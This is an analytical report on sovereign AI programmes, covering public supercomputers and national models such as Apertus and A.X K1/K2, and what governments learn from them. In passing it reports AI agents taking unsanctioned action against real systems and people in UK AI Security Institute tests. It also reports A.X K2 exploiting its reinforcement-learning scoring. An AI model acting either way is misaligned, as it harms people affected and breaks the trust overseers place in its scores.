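# Sovereign AI Programmes as a Way for Governments to Learn About Frontier AI

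## Sovereign AI programmes and what governments hope to learn from them

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to build AI computing power, models or datasets under national control. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) traces the idea to European policy debates around 2020. It became widely known after November 2023, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to many of these programmes, took it up on an earnings call. Governments outside the United States and China now pay for such programmes mainly to protect data, support industry, serve their own languages and depend less on foreign suppliers. Supporters sometimes add that a government that builds AI comes to understand it. Companies in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, build nearly all of the most advanced systems. Governments elsewhere depend heavily on what those companies choose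 to tell them, so even a modest gain in understanding would be useful.

### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recalls that OpenAI's GPT-3 impressed people in 2020, although it struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. A new model of that quality would today be a sub-frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model clearly less capable than the frontier models of its date.

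Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold for frontier AI tend to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold to separate jurisdictions that host a frontier developer from "middle powers" that do not. France and Canada were the borderline cases. Each has a national champion (a domestic company that a government favours with contracts, capital or political support), Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but both companies' models fall below the threshold on estimated compute. The United States and China, which do host frontier developers, hold 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, according to *The Rise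 of Sovereign AI* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Developers make a language model in two broad steps. First, they start with random numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjust them by having the model predict the next fragment of text (a token) over trillions of tokens. The second step, post-training, covers all later training and turns the text predictor into something that follows instructions or operates software. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. A country trains from scratch if it starts with random weights rather than another developer's model. Fine-tuning, which is much cheaper, means training an existing model further on a language, subject or task. The existing model is usually open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained weights and run it.

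### The size of the sovereign AI effort

The August 2026 version of CNAS's index lists 185 sovereign AI projects outside the two leading countries. Of these, 59 per cent are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent are models and 9 per cent are data projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts projects in 67 countries, 40 per cent of which back only one.

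The money is far more concentrated than the projects. In CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. CNAS's total combines announced roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent, and its sources often don't distinguish between them. The project count doesn't reflect size. A model project with a disclosed budget qualifies with $250,000 of public money, so a small fine-tuning effort counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud.

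How much governments learn depends more on the mix of projects than on the total. Most of these programmes build data centres. Only 21 projects were training models from scratch in June 2026, though that is more than double the number at the end of 2024. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases at least one partner is American. Where a supplier installs and runs the system, its engineers presumably gain much of the experience.

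### Five kinds of knowledge

First-hand knowledge comes from a government's own work, staff or tests, rather than from what a developer chooses to tell it. A government might want five kinds of knowledge about AI: inputs and costs; methods; the abilities of released models; unreleased models and developers' plans; and the judgement to weigh other people's claims. A programme can supply one of these without helping with the others.

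*Inputs and costs* are the chips, electricity, data, people and time that a model takes. South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained from scratch under a government programme, is a well-documented case. CNAS records between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 processors running for about 73 days on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

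6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations,

or about a fiftieth of the Californian line. An official with figures like these to hand has a yardstick for the next company that asks for a subsidy.

Japan's LLM-jp, a project of the National Institute of Informatics, publishes its *methods*, or training recipes, in detail. In a July 2026 presentation to a government committee, the institute's director, Sadao Kurohashi, gave the schedule for the first training pass of LLM-jp-4: 6.29, 4.19, 0.84 and then 0.42 trillion tokens, or 11.74 trillion in all (Kurohashi (2026), *FY2025 Results Report*). Frontier developers rarely publish this much detail about their leading models.

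Anyone who can run a test can measure the *abilities of released models*. Kurohashi's team wrote multiple-choice questions about Japanese culture and tested both its own models and other developers' open-weight models on them. The team's best LLM-jp-4 model got 55 per cent right, compared with 34 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 21 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Those results are useful to a ministry choosing software for Japanese schools. Tests can also reveal behaviour that matters for security. Schwab and colleagues relate that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

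Unreleased models and developers' plans stay inside the companies until someone decides to share them. Meta's Llama is the most common base for national models, yet Meta withheld the weights of its later model Muse Spark, partly because the model triggered internal safety thresholds (Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*). A ministry paying for a Llama-based project would have liked to know that early, but could not have learned it from the project itself.

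*Judgement* is harder to define, and perhaps the most valuable of the five. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that people had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The same year, Negele and colleagues reviewed forecasts and technical constraints, and put the plausible window for AI that matches humans at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. The two statements may not conflict, since "approaching human reasoning" is a lower bar, but governments need people who can tell. Without them, officials judge the speaker instead of the claim. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that many European policymakers became more wary of grand claims about AI after visits from the heads of AI companies, because they suspected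 a sales pitch. They may have been right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the claims were true.

### The case that builders understand

Lokke Moerel, a law professor who has advised the Dutch national model GPT-NL, says in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* that those who only make rules for other people's technology "will always be chasing events". Her reasons are dependence and bargaining power. A similar argument about knowledge needs some filling in, and its strongest version goes roughly like this.

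People who have trained a model know things that papers leave out, such as which runs failed, how much of the budget went on cleaning data, and how a test score can rise without the model getting better. This makes them good at judging other developers' announcements. One example is the claim that certain Chinese models cost only a few million dollars to train. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls such figures wildly misleading even where they are correct for the final training run, because they omit earlier experiments and the computing power that a developer's own coding agents consume. Someone who has managed a training budget would ask about both. An official with no such colleague may assume that a few million dollars is enough to build a comparable model.

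Doing one's own research builds the ability to understand and use what others discover, which economists call absorptive capacity. On this view, the national model is almost a by-product, and the return on the money is a group of people who can follow frontier research and whom the government can consult or hire. These people can also check forecasts, so a minister need not rely entirely on a company's word. For example, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. A team with a modest cluster can fit one to its own small models and see how regular the trend is.

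Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also argues that states that cultivate expertise in select areas of frontier AI can "better understand the capabilities and risks of emerging AI technologies" and anticipate disruption. The paper presents this as a plausible benefit but doesn't measure it.

Negele and colleagues find that Europe has "limited strategic awareness of frontier AI progress", where strategic awareness means the ability of institutions to monitor developments at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues find that when middle powers address the models themselves rather than their uses, they mostly build capacity to observe them and seldom impose duties on developers. States that take this approach depend almost entirely on how well they can observe.

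### The case that a distant model teaches little

The opposing view starts from how far behind these models are. According to CNAS's August review, all the national models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier", and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) states that "frontier training sovereignty is out of reach."

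A team of about 25 people built GPT-NL with €13.5 million of public money. In early 2026 its research manager reported that it beat older models such as GPT-3 at summarising text, which is a respectable result for the budget. But GPT-3 could not properly follow instructions, browse the web or use other software, and the incidents that alarmed the UK's testers came from systems that do all of these. A team that has built a better GPT-3 has had no chance to watch the abilities that worry governments emerge in its own training runs.

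Public laboratories differ from frontier developers in more than size. Frontier developers now rely on data from live use of their products and on specialised training environments, some of which they buy under exclusivity agreements, according to Features and Targets. A public laboratory has neither, and its engineers may be learning methods that the leading companies have partly abandoned. Engineers who watch their own model fail at simple tasks could also become falsely confident that AI is overrated, and sincerely tell a minister so.

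Anton Leicht, who writes on the AI policy of middle powers, estimates in *The Moonshot* that a real attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years and need some 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips, around two thousand times the number of older processors used for A.X K1. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". In *Import Imperatives*, he describes the urge to build one's own systems as the core mistake in middle-power strategy. Leicht is writing about power and access, not learning, so his argument applies to learning only if knowledge, like power, is limited to those at the frontier. That may not be so, since governments might learn a good deal from building less advanced systems.

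"Far behind" also covers a wide range. Negele and colleagues put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025, while GPT-NL's team was comparing its work with a model from 2020. The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Training even a small model clearly teaches something about inputs and costs, but no amount of training will reveal a frontier company's release plans. The dispute is over whether the methods and judgement engineers learn at small scale still hold at large scale, and whether any of this knowledge reaches the officials who need it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review that applies research on absorptive capacity to the sovereignty debate, warns that an inventory of national assets cannot settle such questions, and that regulators with strong legal powers may have too few qualified staff to use them.

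### How often governments give learning as a reason

Some official texts name understanding as a purpose. When Japan's science ministry requested ¥2,987 million in August 2023 for the project behind LLM-jp, it wrote that it aimed to clarify how foundation models learn and to accumulate "knowledge and experience" through the research (MEXT's *Research and Development to Ensure the Transparency and Reliability of Generative AI Models* (2023)). In the Netherlands, the applied research organisation TNO leads the GPT-NL project. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) presented the model as a step in "the development of public expertise and experience", although TNO had put digital sovereignty first. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists "deepening understanding of how LLMs work" as the third aim of Singapore's S$70 million programme,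 after training talent and building an industry.

These texts leave unclear whether officials themselves learn about AI from the programmes. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked about its achievements in February 2026, the digital ministry answered that the programme had helped "scientists and engineers in Singapore" acquire the ability to build and fine-tune models (MDDI (2026)). The ministry did not mention any gain in officials' understanding of frontier systems. The Japanese ministry planned to judge its project by papers, participating institutions, technical enquiries from companies, the amount of computing power and the size of the models. None of those indicators would show whether anyone in the ministry had come to understand AI better.

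Governments rarely pursue sovereign AI in order to learn about frontier AI. CNAS names security, the economy, culture and autonomy as the four drivers of sovereign AI. Its list is not quite neutral evidence, because its index includes only projects that serve national security, the economy, or culture and language, which would exclude a programme that existed purely to teach a government about AI. But Dale's independent list of six motives, which includes data privacy and regulatory autonomy, also omits understanding frontier systems. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, finds that governments mainly want to manage their dependence and obtain AI suited to local conditions, and that large-scale dangers seldom figure in the debate. Even when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the reaction abroad was mostly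 about the "kill switch" and much less about what the model could do.

The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* also leaves a better-informed government out of the benefits of national models, though it sets out to make the strongest possible case for them. Its author previously worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The essay argues that national models would provide bargaining power, a shared base for domestic firms to build on, and a fallback if American companies cut off access.

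## What running public computing power teaches

Most sovereign AI projects build or rent computing power, so many governments are most likely to gain first-hand knowledge of AI through this work. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is Europe's most powerful supercomputer. The British government paid for the Isambard-AI machine at the University of Bristol specifically to support AI research. India instead subsidises time on chips that private companies own.

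### Buying the machine

The European supercomputer JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026). Each combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* puts the power draw at 11 megawatts. Of the €500 million total cost, €273 million went to the suppliers Eviden and ParTec for hardware, software and services, and €227 million to power, cooling and staff, according to the public notes of Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. Anyone who handles that budget learns that running a large machine can cost almost as much as buying it.

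The people who know most about buying and running JUPITER don't work for the German government. The federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter of the cost, and EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, paid the other half, according to its announcement, *JUPITER* (2025). But EuroHPC JU bought and owns the machine, and engineers in Jülich run it. Federal officials can presumably ask them for details.

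The British science ministry was more closely involved in buying its computer. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol proposed a system of 3,000 GPUs in July 2023. After a first call in August, the ministry asked for the largest system that the site's 5 megawatts could support, and Nvidia and the manufacturer HPE fitted in 5,448 GH200 chips. The hardware and its data centre cost over £200 million, and running costs bring the total to over £300 million for five to six years of service. Officials learned early that electricity would limit the machine's size. They could also see how the choice of site and a prefabricated data centre sped up the project. Bristol had a car park on a science park with power already available, where planning permission took eight weeks instead of at least six months in the city centre. The first 168 chips were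 running about two weeks after their data centre arrived. A ministry with that experience is better placed to judge a developer's promised opening date.

Buyers also learn about chip supply. JUPITER was supposed to include a smaller section with European-designed Rhea1 processors, but heise's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* reports that these would not be available until 2026 or 2027, and that repeated delays had already made them outdated. The delays are a useful warning for any government that hopes to replace Nvidia soon.

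India's approach probably teaches officials less. *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* (Nandlall) describes it as subsidising shared computing through approved providers. Officials presumably see bids and prices, while the providers' staff deal with electricity and breakdowns. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) classifies India's programme as outsourced and warns that outsourcing can weaken a government's understanding of the technology and so lead to worse contracts. The same worry applies to the Gulf data centres that foreign companies operate.

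### Deciding who gets time

The owner of a public machine has to choose between applicants, and their applications contain information that a government would struggle to get otherwise. One EU competition drew 94 proposals for time on two large machines, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The proposals would show who in Europe was trying to build large models and how much computing they thought they needed. According to LUMI, four start-ups won a total of 8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) to use over twelve months. This was a modest prize, equal to about 230 GPUs per winner running all year.

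The applicants are a skewed sample, though. A company with its own large cluster has little reason to apply, so officials learn least about the developers that matter most. Officials may not read the applications themselves, either. EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German body, jointly allocate JUPITER's time. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) reports that the German language-model project OpenGPT-X had to apply to the Gauss Centre every year and pass peer review to use an earlier Jülich machine. Reviewers in such a process are usually academics, who may not pass on what they learn about a project's plans. The EU competition partly addressed this by expecting the winners to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

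Whoever allocates computing time also has to work out how much other research a model would displace. Training Lucie 7B, a French open-source language model, took 574,564 GPU-hours on the newest part of France's Jean Zay supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts that at roughly 5 per cent of the annual budget of GPU-hours for that part's 1,456 GPUs. Apertus, a Swiss model with ten times as many parameters, took around 6 million GPU-hours, which would have used nearly half of that budget.

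People who regularly do such calculations can also judge their own government's announcements. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, "designed to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand*, 2026). The prize was up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing resources for one year, according to Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo. If this means 2.5 per cent of the combined capacity of JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo, it would equal about 800 GH200 chips running all year, based on the speeds listed for the three machines in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). At the speed per chip that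 the Apertus team reached, those chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. An official who could do this calculation would know to ask about any other computing power the consortium may have.

### Keeping large jobs running

The best record of this stage comes from Alps, a third public machine, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to keep up to 4,096 GH200 chips working on a single model for about three months.

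Much of the trouble came from the software that the training ran on. A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing servers during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had validated for the machine still contained it. A faulty Nvidia library made jobs crash as they started, rarely in small tests and almost always at full scale. Other scientists' work on the shared disks slowed the training, so the engineers moved the training data to faster flash storage. They also found they could speed up training within the same power limit by giving less power to memory and more to the processor.

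After these and other fixes, the model trained on 4,096 chips at around 80 per cent of the speed that perfect scaling from a small job would give. Raffi and colleagues ran tests on JUPITER, Alps, Leonardo and LUMI and found that chips could spend 30 to 80 per cent of a job's running time exchanging data once the job spread over even a few servers, depending on how the programmers had divided the work. They also warn that tests on an otherwise quiet machine can be misleading, because jobs on a shared machine interfere with one another.

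So a government that owns such a machine indirectly employs people who know why a large cluster performs below its specification. But these people work in computing centres and universities, and the suppliers learn alongside them. Nvidia and HPE employees helped write the Alps account, and several of the fixes were added to Nvidia's own software. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the sovereign infrastructure projects it tracks. Nvidia therefore probably knows more about how sovereign AI clusters fail than any of the governments that own them.

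### What an operator can and cannot see

An operator can see how many chips a job uses and for how long, how much electricity they draw, how much of their capacity is in use, and when they fail. Some of these measurements are more reliable than published figures. Kieckhefen and colleagues measured 514 watts per GPU while training a weather model on JUPITER. If all 23,536 chips drew that much, they alone would need about 12 megawatts, more than the 11 megawatts HotHardware gives for the whole machine.

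An operator also learns how to convert chips and hours into training compute. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a set of brain-imaging models that took 315,973 chip-hours on JUPITER and 9.4 × 10^22 operations. That is about 83 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a twelfth of the rated speed. The figures in *Apertus* (2025) imply that the Swiss team got about 310 trillion from the same type of chip. An outsider who knew only how many chips a company used and for how long could easily misjudge its training compute by a factor of three or four. The total for the brain models leaves out training attempts that the team later replaced. Those hours would still appear in the operator's accounts, which is useful when developers report only the final run.

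None of this reveals what a model can do, because an operator's knowledge of AI training can be almost completely separate from knowledge of AI models. The largest AI training job on record for JUPITER used 20,480 chips, but it was a speed test of a weather model with 2.4 billion parameters. The full training run, of a smaller version, used 1,536 chips for what works out at about twelve days. An official who watched only job sizes would have taken the speed test for the most advanced AI on the machine. Raffi and colleagues didn't even need a model for their experiments. Their software reproduces the data traffic of AI training but replaces the calculations with timed pauses, and they still learn a great deal from it about how the machines behave.

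Running a public machine also reveals little about private users' methods. On Alps, users bring their own software in sealed packages called containers. CSCS engineers learned about the design of Apertus because its team asked them to fix an unusual component, and the engineers wrote a faster version of it. A company that wants to protect its secrets doesn't have to ask for such help. Administrators may be technically able to read users' files, but McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI to keep users with sensitive data separate from one another, and few companies would use a public machine if its operator read their files.

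Users can also divide their work between machines. It is unclear what the largest AI job on Isambard-AI has been, but *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) documents a small one, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 24 GPUs. The project used 700 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, 500 on another British machine and 2,500 on Microsoft's commercial cloud, so Bristol's staff could have seen less than a fifth of the project's computing.

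### Whether owning computers reveals the pace of progress

When Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, he said that Germany and Europe had "every opportunity to catch up and then keep pace" with the United States and China in AI, SpaceDaily reported. In June 2026 JUPITER ranked fifth on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, as Kieckhefen and colleagues note. That ranking is a poor guide to how it compares with AI companies' machines, because the list covers only machines whose owners submit results on a scientific benchmark, and AI companies rarely do.

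Coles and colleagues noted in April 2026 that companies and governments had announced data centres with around 100,000 GPUs and power needs approaching a gigawatt. Such a data centre would have over four times as many chips as JUPITER and need around 90 times as much power. At the speed per chip that the Apertus team reached, and with no other users, JUPITER would take more than five months to perform the 10^26 operations in California's threshold, Isambard-AI nearly two years, and 100,000 of the same chips about five weeks. Newer chips would be faster. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of roughly 100,000 processors each, with €20 billion of public money, which Chatham House puts at about 5 per cent of the planned spending on Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI leads.

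A public machine is therefore too small to show what happens at the frontier, and running one probably won't show its owner how fast the frontier is moving either. The hardware stays much the same for years after the purchase. When Bristol chose its chips in 2023, they were the most capable available with mature software, but by 2026 leading developers had moved on to a newer generation. The owner will notice new chips and can see how their prices and delivery times change. But frontier models also improve through better methods and data, and nobody brings those to Jülich or Bristol. Officials could learn something about the pace by running each new open-weight model on a public machine and comparing it with the last, but they would learn this from the tests, which need only a small part of such a machine.

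### Checking companies' investment claims

Supporters of public computing reasonably reply that a government needs to know about costs and supply even if it learns nothing about models. Companies keep asking governments for land, electricity and subsidies, and governments have to check the companies' figures.

At the sites that Coles and colleagues mention, a gigawatt shared among 100,000 GPUs would be 10 kilowatts each, while Isambard-AI uses less than one kilowatt per GPU. Newer chips use more power, but a gigawatt site probably still holds several hundred thousand of them, or else the power figure refers to a later stage of construction. An experienced operator would ask which explanation is correct.

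Governments can check costs in a similar way. Nandlall reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank plans a first phase of data centres in France that would cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts by 2031, or about €14.5 billion per gigawatt. JUPITER's hardware contract cost roughly €25 billion per gigawatt, excluding power and cooling, and Isambard-AI cost at least £40 billion per gigawatt, including its data centre. The price of computing power per watt may have changed since then, but anyone who had worked on either purchase would want to know whether SoftBank's figure includes the chips, because if it doesn't, someone else will have to pay for them.

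Including running costs, JUPITER cost about €21,000 per chip and Isambard-AI at least £55,000, roughly three times as much. These totals are public, so a government can ask why they differ without owning a supercomputer. The two budgets cover different things, and JUPITER's buyers may have got a better price for a much larger order. Outsiders can only guess how much each of these matters, but the owners can check their contracts.

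## What training or adapting a national model teaches

The people who know how a model works are mostly the ones who made it, and running a supercomputer teaches little about the models on it. Two national teams have written unusually frank accounts of making a model. Engineers from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months for a South Korean government competition and described the work in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Neither account is complete, because developers choose which failures to admit, but they show much of what a team learns by training a model from scratch and would miss by adapting another developer's model.

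### Text and tokens

The Apertus team trained its model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even from copies made before the owner opted out. That meant checking the current preferences of a huge number of sites. Coles and colleagues recount that internet providers mistook heavy crawling from CSCS for an attack. Blocking the centre's addresses would have cut off scientists on unrelated projects from outside services. The Swiss can now tell a regulator that developers can honour opt-outs retroactively for a model of this size, and can warn other centres about the side effects.

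SK Telecom learned how little Korean text there is. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on the successor to A.X K1, gives 1.37 trillion tokens for the company's own crawl of the Korean web and 9.1 trillion for its English web text. In the first stage of training, the team used 82 per cent of the Korean text but only 40 per cent of the English, because it had too little Korean to be as selective. Figures like these could help a ministry decide whether to pay for scanning old books. Training from scratch can still involve foreign help. The largest part of the English text came from a collection that Nvidia publishes, and the team used other developers' open models to generate some of the additional training examples.

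A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The Swiss compared the tokenizers of four foreign models on 55 languages and adapted Mistral's, which treated the languages most evenly. SK Telecom made its own. An average sample of general Korean text takes 527 tokens with SK Telecom's tokenizer, 812 with one from OpenAI and 906 with Alibaba's. Developers usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token a Korean customer would pay OpenAI about 54% more than SK Telecom for the same text. Any government negotiating a contract for a foreign chatbot should know how many tokens the chatbot's tokenizer needs for text in its own language. It can find out without training a model, though people who have built a tokenizer are more likely to think of asking.

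### Design and small trial runs

Apertus is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, while A.X K1 is a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer of A.X K1 contains 192 groups of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. The Swiss team also investigated using a mixture of experts for Apertus but didn't think it had reduced the risks enough to use one in the first version.

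Testing each design at full size would cost as much as training the model itself, so both teams ran small trials. They judged these by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. According to *Apertus*, a standard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.037 after 100 billion tokens. Changing the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, brought the loss down to 2.002. A new activation function, a small formula inside the network, brought it down to 1.997.

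When the team combined the changes behind these small gains in a model with 3 billion parameters, it matched the standard design's loss with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. If the saving held for the 70-billion-parameter model, which the team couldn't afford to check, it would amount to millions of GPU-hours. Each of the smaller trials took about 9 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/7,500 of the final run. People who have done this work know that a difference in the second decimal place can matter a great deal, and that they are betting it will hold at a larger scale.

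SK Telecom tried to reduce the compute needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, by having some layers use only nearby text. This worked well in small experiments but became unreliable when the team spread long documents over many chips, so the team dropped it. The team also rejected a newer optimizer, Muon, because it slowed training down in the company's software. A newcomer who reads only about the features a team kept may repeat such failed attempts.

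Some settings are too expensive to find by trial and error at full size. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. Another is the size of the batch. SK Telecom took both from a published scaling law for mixture-of-experts models, in which *C* is the planned training compute:

learning rate = 1.1576 × C^(−0.1529)

batch size = 0.0694 × C^(0.3644) tokens

With *C* at 2.548 × 10^24 operations, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.000215 and a batch of about 54 million tokens. The team used a learning rate of 0.00021. It chose a batch of 64 million tokens because larger batches used the chips more fully.

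The Swiss team had no time to work out such rules for its own design, and suspects that its larger Apertus model is worse as a result. Developers normally lower the learning rate near the end of training, which makes the loss fall faster. For this model, lowering it made little difference. The team's main explanation is that the learning rate had been too low all along, which would mean that the same budget could have produced a better model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, warns of a "design tax" on teams that haven't trained a large model before, and this may be an example.

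### The main run

SK Telecom based its computing budget for A.X K1 on the 1,024 H200 chips it expected to have for 75 days. It assumed that each chip would perform 384 trillion useful operations per second, a speed it had estimated from a paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model. Multiplying these figures gives the 2.548 × 10^24 operations in the formulas above.

The first configuration the team measured reached only 95 trillion operations per second per chip. In a mixture of experts, chips must constantly send tokens to whichever other chips hold the right experts. The team had spread the experts over groups of 32 chips, and the network between the servers was too slow for this traffic. Switching to groups of eight raised the speed to 261 trillion. The team also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster, and merged some steps of the calculation,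 raising the speed to 302 trillion. This was still a fifth below the planned speed, so the company expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips several days into the run.

The run's total compute is harder to estimate than it looks. The earlier rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gave about 2 × 10^24 operations for 10 trillion tokens. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* describes three stages of training that total only 9.26 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^24. But 1,536 chips running for 73 days at the best measured speed would perform 2.9 × 10^24. The estimates differ because the first days had fewer chips, large clusters lose time to faults, and the rule of thumb leaves out some arithmetic. Even an outsider who knew the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run could therefore be wrong by half.

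Apertus is a smaller model than A.X K1 but took more compute to train, because every token passes through all 70 billion of its parameters. The rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the team's more detailed calculation gives 6.74 × 10^24, over three times the figure for A.X K1. The often-quoted 6 million GPU-hours is close to what 15 trillion tokens would take at the team's best speed, without failures, downtime or the slow early weeks. To repeat the run on a machine that is already set up, the team suggests allowing 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, so a budget based on the 6 million figure would cover only about two-thirds of the run.

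The Swiss team expected something to break every few hours, so it saved the model's state every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. Training was surprisingly stable, with only one invalid result, which the team blames on faulty hardware. Late in the run, the engineers switched to 8-bit numbers to save time. This made training 26 per cent faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and they went back to an earlier saved state and continued with 16-bit numbers. SK Telecom trained successfully with 8-bit numbers, so whether the technique works evidently depends on details beyond the choice of number format.

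Training small models also caused unexpected problems. After CSCS had fixed its storage for the 70-billion-parameter model, Coles and colleagues saw similar problems return with the 8-billion-parameter model, because it processed text faster and so put more strain on the disks.

### Post-training and evaluation

SK Telecom fine-tuned two copies of A.X K1, one to reason at length before answering and one to answer directly. It then averaged their parameters, giving the reasoning copy a weight of 0.8. The combined model sometimes reasoned when it should have answered directly, so the team trained it further on questions paired with both kinds of answer. The team finished with reinforcement learning, which covered only instruction following.

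For A.X K2 the company used reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks and ran into two problems. In some runs the model's scores rose and then collapsed, because one program generated the model's answers while another adjusted its parameters, and the two rounded numbers differently. A standard correction didn't help, and training became stable only when both programs used the same number format. The second problem is one that safety researchers worry about. When the team trained a single skill, the model often learned to exploit the scoring for that skill while getting worse at others. To remedy this, the team trained several skills together. An engineer who has watched a model exploit its scoring will probably take similar reports from leading developers seriously and have some idea of what to ask about them.

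Developers who evaluate their own models learn to be sceptical of test scores, including their own. In January 2026 SK Telecom reported that A.X K1 scored 36 on a test of reasoning over long documents, but in August the *A.X K2 Technical Report* gave the same model 26 on the same test. Its score on a test of customer service for a telecoms company rose from 58 to 86, although the later figure seems to come from an outside tester. Unless SK Telecom changed the model in between, these differences must come from how the tests were run. The company also found that 87 of the 503 questions in a supposedly English test contained Chinese characters. Leaving them out moved A.X K2 from third to second place among four models. SK Telecom published both rankings, but a less scrupulous developer could have published only the better one, and a minister reading the press release would not have known about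 the other.

### What a second model adds

A team can learn more from its second large model than from its first, because it can compare the two. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but still uses 33 billion per token. Training it on about 8.5 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb, 15 per cent less than for A.X K1. The training ran for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and used roughly a third of the earlier chip-hours. Yet the score rose from 8 to 28 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 1 to 46 per cent on Apex, a difficult mathematics test.

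SK Telecom credits much of the improvement to selecting training text more strictly. But the company also changed its post-training, and stronger open models had become available to generate training examples, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed. Still, the company has seen for itself that a model can improve greatly within a year without more training compute.

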